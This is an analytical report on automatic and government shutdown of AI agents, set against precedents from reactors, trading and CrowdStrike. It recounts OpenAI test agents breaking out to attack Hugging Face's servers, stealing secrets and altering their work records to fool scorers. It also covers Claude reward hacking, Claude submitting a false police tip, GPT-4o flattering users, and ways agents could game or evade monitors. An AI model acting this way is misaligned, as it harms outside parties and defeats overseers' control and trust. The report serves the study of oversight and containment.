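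The rebuild had removed stored information but left the causes of the behaviour in place. OpenAI later found that the research model's training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. The tasks were also unchanged. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An agent with an apparently impossible task and a very large allowance of reasoning to use on it still had strong reason to look for outside help.

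It was hard to clean the service completely by resetting it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage after the rebuild, and they used it to regain administrator access. The two groups did not have to run at the same time for this to happen.

In an earlier reset, Anthropic also dealt with the cause. In February 2026 the company saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or earning rewards in training without doing the task as intended. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model learned these habits, and changed the training tasks to keep it from learning them again.

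Early detection limited the loss to three days, but the rollback did not solve the wider problem. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. It suspects that the faults it missed contributed to its later incidents. Warnings about some of those incidents reached human reviewers, who wrongly dismissed them as false positives, much as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

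### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

After the incident, OpenAI introduced a rule that responders must pause an activity unless they can clear a severe alarm within 30 minutes. Previously, the activity would continue unless somebody made the case for stopping it.

The alarm on 27 June was real, so the responders could not have shown that it was false, and the rule would have required a pause 14 days before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. But the rule would have applied only if somebody had classed the alarm as severe, and the staff on duty evidently did not think it was.

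The rule would also have saved time on 19 July:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security alarm fires |
| 12:33 | Latest time for a pause under the new rule |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |

The actual response took five hours and 34 minutes, and a pause at 12:33 would have prevented both intervening breaches. According to Axios, the stolen secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The alarm had fired by then, but a slower detector might have been open to tampering before it reported anything.

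However, responders can pause only the runs they can identify, and OpenAI did not immediately know which ones had caused the alarm. It is therefore building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond, so their response would work like a keep-alive signal. OpenAI eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

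Automatic shutdown would remove the human judgement that failed on 27 June, but it would also shut systems down by mistake more often. Tests are a good place to start, because a company can usually repeat an interrupted run easily. Anthropic already does something similar. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online, a classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

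Training is harder to protect this way. If a model earns less reward whenever a monitor trips, it may learn to evade detection instead of avoiding the violation. Anthropic modified its classifier for training runs to avoid encouraging this, and it kept some high-risk training tasks on hold until people could review them.

OpenAI is also adding a form of hidden monitoring it calls "deception-based tripwires". A common example in computer security is a fake password that no legitimate task needs. Any attempt to use it is strong evidence of a violation, so such a tripwire should raise few false alarms even when violations are rare. The tripwire would be much less useful if one agent recognised the fake and told the others, as the agents in this incident were well placed to do.

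### Reading reasoning or watching the network

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, helped investigate the attack. The records were so large and complicated that the investigators had to use AI models to analyse them. Greenblatt found that the models' analyses often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Kahn takes this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models' reasoning. He would put more trust in the methods companies use against dishonest employees, such as strict permissions and real-time network monitoring.

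Greenblatt's experience does not quite support such a broad conclusion. Recognising that one agent is discussing a break-in is much easier than explaining what hundreds of agents did over several days, and a monitor that does the first well could be useful even if it is bad at the second. OpenAI ran the second-model reviewer from its coding product on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

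The timeline also supports Kahn's preference. The alarms that reached responders on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from conventional monitoring of OpenAI's systems, while the reasoning monitors were absent. But the first alarm also shows the weakness of relying on network activity alone. Staff traced the unusual traffic to the right agents but did not see why the traffic mattered. The agents' reasoning might have made their intentions harder to dismiss.

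It would be sensible to use both reasoning monitors and network monitors, because they fail for different reasons. Reasoning monitors need readable reasoning, and Greenblatt warns that future agents may not produce it. Network monitors do not need it, but they can mistake a prohibited attack for an authorised exercise. Neither is much use if the agent can alter the records that the monitor reads. In this incident, some agents tried to alter the records of their own work to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs its scorers and monitors used, and little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

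### Anthropic's search and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It examined about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The first search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so it missed this incident.

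Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This suggests that serious violations are rare, provided the scan and Claude's review did not miss the same kinds of violations as the original monitoring. The result offers much less reassurance about response time, since a search of old records can only find violations that have already happened.

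In October, Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. For example, Claude submitted forms it should not have submitted and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found did little real-world harm.

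In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

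Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did not damage the investigation, because it was marked as spam in the records of the police website, which had no connection with Anthropic, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

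This was partly a failure of the limit itself. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. A detector that checked only for breaches of these instructions might have missed the tip. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

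### Restoring an earlier GPT-4o

A public product can be easier to reset than a research system. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and agreed with them too readily, and many users posted examples online. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

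OpenAI had an advantage here that it lacked in July 2026, because millions of people were using the model and the public could detect the fault. The company also controlled the servers, had an older version ready, and faced no resistance from the model. Restoring that version removed the behaviour but could not undo the effects of any bad advice users had already followed.

After releasing the update, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because its measurements and trials with users looked good. As with the decision of 27 June 2026, people inside the company had noticed something before the harm occurred, but the company did not stop.

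### The cases outsiders do not see

These accounts come mostly from the companies whose systems failed. METR and Redwood independently reviewed the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Their review therefore did not cover the first sign in May, the decision on 27 June or the response on 19 July, which are the parts most relevant to shutdown. Kahn adds that the investigators had six days on site and no access to the research model, and that OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs.

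The investigators got about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and METR praised OpenAI for providing them. Readers can also check the dates of the intrusion against Hugging Face's own account. On other points, OpenAI's admissions are more credible than its reassurances. It had little reason to invent the mistaken advice of 27 June, but it has an obvious interest in people believing that its new monitor would have prevented the attack.

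The cases are also a biased sample. If a monitor stops an agent within seconds, there is no victim to notify and little for a newspaper to report, so the successes mostly stay private. Violations that nobody has detected are also missing, as Anthropic's January incident was until August. We therefore can't use the 54-day delay to estimate how long companies usually take. For a better estimate, companies would have to publish every instance in which a monitor was triggered, including false alarms, with the time from the violation to the stop.

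## The record of automatic shutdown in other industries

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission already publishes something like this record for reactors. Plant operators must report unexpected events, and the commission reviews each report and counts the unplanned rapid shutdowns. There are also detailed public accounts of automatic controls that failed in stock trading and computer security.

### Reactor trips and chemical-plant shutdowns

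Engineers call the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor a trip or a scram. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and the rate of the nuclear reaction. If a reading passes its limit, a protection system inserts control rods that absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and this design is fail-closed because the rods also drop if the power fails.

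Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, in which sensors feed a logic unit that can close valves or stop pumps. Engineers keep these systems separate from the ordinary controls because a fault in those controls is one of the main dangers. Suppose a plant's controls use a float to decide when to stop filling a tank. If the float sticks at half full, the controls keep pumping. A shutdown system that relied on the same float would not act either, so it needs its own sensor, logic and valve. An AI monitor that relies on an agent's own record of its spending has the same weakness as a shutdown system that shares the float.

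Rapid reactor shutdowns, called scrams, are rare. The NRC counted about 50 unplanned scrams in the 2007 financial year, when the United States had about 104 reactors. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally by the industry website NukeWorker, lists about 780 since 2011. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the present fleet at 95, so a typical reactor has roughly one scram every two years. Automatic systems started about 60% of the scrams in NukeWorker's tally, and operators started the rest. Control-room staff evidently do use their power to stop a reactor. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had a correct alarm on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue.

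These totals do not separate false trips from genuine ones, and the distinction is often unclear. If a pump fails and the pressure passes its limit, the trip is genuine even if the core would not have been damaged. Designers reduce trips caused by faulty sensors by requiring agreement between channels, commonly two out of four.

A needless reactor trip is expensive. According to NukeWorker, reactors have recently taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a trip. A reactor that trips every two years spends about 1.5% of its time recovering, while one that tripped every month would spend more than a third. Operators can tolerate a cautious protection system because they normally keep the reactor well within its limits. A company whose monitor raises 1,000 false alarms a day can't respond to each one the way a reactor operator responds to a trip.

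### Heat after the reaction stops

A reactor still needs cooling to be safe after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive products of earlier reactions continue to decay and heat the fuel. Immediately after shutdown, this heat is more than 6% of the reactor's full thermal power. It falls to roughly 1% within a few hours and about 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day.

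When the earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors operating at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The tsunami then flooded the emergency power supplies, cooling failed, and all three cores melted. The automatic shutdown had worked, but the plant could not keep the reactors in a safe state afterwards.

Stopping an AI agent can also leave work that somebody has to finish. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new bank, some staff may be paid twice and others not at all. The shutdown plan has to specify who will take over the payroll and what records they will need, and the system that takes over must not depend on the one that was stopped.

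### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, slightly more than the commonly quoted $440 million. The figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the order's findings.

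A technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had relied on a counter to stop sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. When the new orders activated it by accident, it kept sending orders regardless of how many had already been filled.

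Knight had warnings and a monitor, but neither could stop the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades were made, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. A person watching it had to remember the limit, notice that the total had passed it, and find someone who could stop the system.

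The account that received the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which it had accumulated at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a control that rejected orders once the account reached its limit would have acted within about a second. Knight had not connected the limit to any such control, although one of its other trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

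An attempted reset then increased the loss. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old function was still on those servers, so they began sending faulty orders too. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

American rules already required better controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have systems that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Most of the rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. In that review, it listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended,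 but did not consider what would happen if the software that sent the orders malfunctioned.

This is the clearest precedent for economic control of AI agents. A cap works at machine speed if software checks it before each transaction, as ZeroCopy's supervisor does. Knight's limit was listed, but exceeding it didn't block orders. A rule that requires companies to have limits will not help much unless somebody checks that exceeding one blocks an order.

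### The rush to trade before a halt

A stock market circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set percentage, to give investors time to gather information. The United States introduced one in 1988, after the 1987 crash. The thresholds are public, so investors can act before the market reaches them. Economists call the result the magnet effect, because a market close to its threshold appears to be drawn towards it.

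China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by more than 7%, the market closed for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index passed both thresholds, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it passed both again, and this time it reached the second one minute after trading resumed (DW, *China shares trade suspended*). The market had been open for less than half an hour (Cendrowski, 2016, *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes*). The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening and said it had amplified the market's swings.

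Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain how this could happen even if nobody panics. Their model has two investors, and the more optimistic one borrows money to hold more shares. Suppose the optimist has $100 and borrows another $100 to hold shares worth $200.

1. While the market is open, the optimist can sell shares as prices fall and use the money to reduce the debt.
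2. If the market closes, the optimist can't sell. A large enough fall in the shares' value would then leave too little to repay the loan.
3. The optimist therefore sells before the halt, and has to be free of debt when it begins.
4. The pessimist has to be willing to hold shares at the price when the market closes, so the price falls to what the pessimist thinks they are worth.
5. This extra fall brings the market closer to the threshold.

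In the model's main example, the optimist's beliefs are correct, so the early selling is a sensible response to the rule. Early in the day, volatility (how widely the price swings) reaches 6% as the market nears the threshold of a 5% fall, almost twice the level without a circuit breaker. The rule does help by making price ranges above 6.5% in a day less common, but it makes ranges between 4.5% and 6.5% more common.

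In the model, a regulator who used price records from before the circuit breaker existed would underestimate how often it would trip, because the rule changes how people trade. A company could make the same mistake by using its AI agents' old spending records to estimate how often a new cap would halt them.

### Does the magnet effect appear in real markets?

The published paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds a test on real trades. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the test used trades in American stock-index futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, trading increased, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and further falls became more likely. These findings fit the model, but markets tend to be more volatile in a crash anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the threshold caused.

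Evidence from March 2020, when the American circuit breaker tripped four times in ten days, points the other way. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged purchases of badly hit stocks and helped to stabilise the market. The exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. That conclusion deserves less weight than an outsider's because the exchanges run the circuit breakers.

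The timing makes these four halts a weak test of the magnet effect. Three came within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time during the regular session to rush to sell before the halt. Prices slid towards the threshold for about two hours only on 18 March. The first two American thresholds, falls of 7% and 13%, are also further apart than China's were, and the market never reached the second in March 2020.

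Hui Chen told Vereckey that a threshold too close to a market's normal movements is likely to backfire, and that regulators should look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. In a separate model, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found that basing the halt on volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect.

Circuit breakers can trip often in a turbulent year, as South Korea's did in 2026. On 6 November, the country's main stock market fell more than 8% within minutes of opening, and trading halted for 20 minutes. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). South Korea also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, which briefly suspends computer-driven trading. By late July it had tripped 43 times on the main market. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers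 hit record high*, reports that prices often kept falling until they triggered the full halt. The sidecar may have slowed some of these falls, but a mild response can't be relied on to make a severe one unnecessary.

The studies disagree about whether traders rush or hold back, but either response would mean that a known threshold changes behaviour before the market reaches it. For AI agents, the direction probably depends on whose conduct triggers the halt. If each of 20 purchasing agents has its own $500 cap, an agent trying to keep running has a reason to stay just below it. If all 20 share a $10,000 budget and a monitor freezes them together when it runs out, each has a reason to buy before the others use up the money, which makes the budget run out sooner. Hiding the threshold would prevent agents from timing their purchases to an exact limit, but the known possibility of a shared freeze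 would still give them a reason to buy early.

### A monitor that stopped 8.5 million computers

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of an attack and can block malicious programs. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

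The update told Falcon to check a 21st piece of information, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that tests had missed the mismatch because the 21st item could match anything in every earlier test and update, so Falcon never had to read it. A separate program that checked new rules before release also assumed there would be 21 items. This was a common-cause failure, because the check shared a wrong assumption with the rules it was checking.

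Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can observe the whole machine and block an attack before it takes effect. An ordinary program that crashes usually closes without harming anything else, but a fault in the kernel stops the whole machine. A monitor placed where it is hard to evade can therefore do more damage when it fails. A fault in Guillotine's hypervisor could similarly disrupt any service that relied on the model it contained.

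CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it did not repair machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. It took until 29 July, ten days later, for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to be back online.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon software in stages, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once to protect customers quickly from new attacks. If it had first sent these rules to 1% of the affected machines and waited for reports, the fault would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since started releasing detection rules in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

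AI companies face the same choice when they discover a new way for agents to evade a monitor. An immediate update closes the gap everywhere but could halt every agent by mistake. A staged update limits that damage but leaves some agents poorly monitored for longer. Pausing only the riskiest actions on machines still waiting for the update would be a reasonable compromise.

### Conditions that AI systems lack

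Automatic shutdown has worked best where engineers know which state is safe, can measure the limit, test the equipment regularly, and are dealing with a process that does not plan around the shutdown. AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Reactor | Stock market | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe state | Reaction stopped and core cooled | Trading paused | Depends on the task |
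| Measurable limit | Temperature or pressure | Percentage fall in an index | Spending or computing power, but not intent |
| Regular testing | Routine | Several times a year | Easy for the actuator, harder for the detector |
| No planning around the limit | Yes | No | No |

Testing is the part of the stock market circuit breaker that AI companies could copy most easily. The services that distribute American market data test the breaker four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two of the tests. In 2019, while preparing to practise a full-day closure, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for opening the next morning, and they have since agreed on a common procedure. An AI company could practise revoking an agent's credentials, handing its work to a person and restarting the agent. If a model can't reach the mechanism that shuts it down, it can't spoil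 this part of the test even if it recognises the drill. But a model that suspects a test could change its behaviour, which would make a test of the detector misleading.

Many agents have a safe state, but not all do. A purchasing agent can usually stop for an hour without much harm, but an agent driving a vehicle can't. Companies can often create a safe state by dividing an agent's work into steps that each leave the accounts or files in order.

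Rules about deception or intent still have no measurable limit, which is a more serious problem. A reactor's protection system can respond to a high temperature without having to decide whether it was justified.

Of the ways AI agents differ from industrial processes, industrial experience helps least with their ability to plan. A reactor's temperature doesn't depend on where engineers set the shutdown threshold, but traders change their behavior when they know where a halt will occur, and a capable agent may do the same. Low rates of automatic shutdown at nuclear plants are therefore poor evidence of how often such an agent would reach its limit or get around it. Trading halts are a closer comparison, but traders cannot rewrite the index that triggers a halt, whereas some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own work.

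## Case studies of whether a government stop order could be carried out

A government that wants to stop an AI system usually has to order a company to do it. The order works only if the company falls under the government's jurisdiction and still has control of the system. Applying the 2026 proposals to two incidents, one real and one invented, shows several ways an order could fail.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

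The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to restrict or stop a system. It covers companies that offer others a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

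Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring the ability to return to an earlier version, which is the bill's form of reset, along with milder measures such as throttling. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to carry out a shutdown.

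The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
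- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The third trigger requires no damage. A purchasing agent might meet it by leaving one $40 order out of the log that its monitor reads, although the bill does not define concealment and a lawyer could argue that the omission was a mistake. Someone would also have to discover the missing order, for example by using a second monitor, hidden from the agent, that reads the bank account instead of the log.

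A company that received an order would have to preserve the system's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The department would then check by audit or inspection. The bill itself sets no deadline for responding, though an order could.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that took the full 48 hours to ask might have to obey a mistaken order for a week before getting an answer. It would also have 60 days to take the case to a federal appeals court in Washington.

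A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system could pay the larger fine out of that revenue and keep the system running. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene. Court intervention would threaten a rich company more than fines would, but it would take longer.

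Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It might have a better chance in the next session, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there.

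### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face may have won the bill attention, but it cannot have shaped the draft on Lieu's website, which is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. That may be why the bill fits the attack poorly. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack, and Broadband Breakfast describes the attack as the breach behind the bill.

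The main difficulty is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test of hacking skills. The exclusion is sensible because testers routinely encourage models to hide things from monitors, and a company that had to report every such result to the government might run fewer tests.

OpenAI could still lose the argument, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's. On that reading, the test legally ended when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the agents were working on a structured test throughout. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays within the test environment.

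It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that nobody outside the company can use, such as the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI would probably qualify as a covered company because of its public products, and whether a system is covered depends only on its development cost. But the sales and revenue tests for a covered company refer to "such technology", and a court might conclude that the same system has to meet all the tests.

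An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues for the bill by citing the OpenAI attack and three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies, calling them "warning shots". Like the OpenAI attack, the Claude incidents arose in internal evaluations, so the exclusion could apply to every example cited.

Even if the bill had applied, the government might have learned of the incident too late. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI's on-call staff had recognised the 27 June alarm as a covered incident, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The staff instead advised that the test could continue, so the 15 days might not have begun until much later.

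### California's proposal

California may act sooner than Congress. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on AI safety, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which opens by referring to agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported, but did not require one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names the four advisers, who included two professors, a former White House science adviser and a former technology executive.

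The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that officials would use the power when a company refused to contain a system itself. The recommendations are not yet law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

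The recommendations improve on the federal bill in two ways that matter for the Hugging Face case. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as public release, so a research model would be less likely to be overlooked. Companies would also have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the 15 days California now allows. The table shows when each deadline would have fallen, depending on when OpenAI's staff recognised the problem. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

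| Date staff recognise an incident | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, first sign of the message board | 10 June | 28 May |
| 27 June, first security alarm | 12 July | 29 June |
| 20 July, OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 4 August | 22 July |

The shorter deadline is decisive only in the middle row. Either deadline would have given officials a month's warning in the first row, and both are too late in the last.

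California would also make developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut a model down. The federal bill requires companies to maintain this ability, but provides for checking a shutdown only after an emergency order. Knight Capital's controls had passed the company's own review, and a demonstration would be more likely than such a review to expose a shutdown mechanism that is documented but doesn't work.

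A state's power is narrower than the federal government's. California can give orders to the many AI companies based there, but a company's models may run in data centres in other states. Congress might also override state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors has since proposed to override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast, but has not published the new text.

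### The European Union and Britain

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that the person overseeing the system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This person normally works for the organisation using the system, so the article provides a way to shut the system down but doesn't give any official the power to order a shutdown.

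Another part of the Act allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. This power is closer to a government stop order, but regulators designed it for products that break the rules, not for an agent that has to stop within minutes. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so European law might not cover an attack that began in an internal test, for much the same reason as with the American bill.

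*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a kill switch on the grounds that a switch in Britain would not affect systems created in the United States. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch for protection against a foreign superintelligence, but a weaker objection to having one. An American model may run on computers in Britain, and a British company may build an agent on it. In either case, British officials could have someone within reach to give an order to.

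### Cutting the electricity

If a company will not or cannot stop its system, officials might try to cut the power. In October 2026, four political scientists examined this option in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). They place it last of six escalating responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

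| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer or user of the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
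| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force others to cut its network links | Network companies and the data centre's landlord | Officials miss one of many links, or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6 | Cut it off from the electricity grid | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

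The steps in a shutdown can fail together by chance or because the AI system interferes with them. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or supply false records so that nobody saw a reason to order one.

The main example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the retrained agent or the computers it runs on.

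The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help in this case. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one agent, so the Secretary could not give it an order. The developer might well be large enough, but it has no means of stopping the agent. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current proposals in general, which they think concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

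Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) concludes that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". The rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Officials could eventually get a court order, but the system might copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

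Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail. Besides legal and institutional uncertainties, these include the difficulty of finding the building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be at any of many fairly small sites. Backup power is another obstacle. In two recent events, data centres kept running on their own supplies after losing their grid connection.

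The American government has relied on data centres' ability to keep working without grid power. According to Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave in July 2026, so that residents would have more grid power for air conditioning. An order meant to stop an AI agent would have to cover the generators and batteries as well as the grid.

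The sixth step is therefore weakest when the operator refuses to help, which is when officials need it most. A cooperative operator can switch off the computers and generators without involving the power company. One who refuses can keep the computers running on the generators after the grid connection is cut. The cut would still put pressure on the operator, who would eventually need more fuel, but it would not stop the agent that day.

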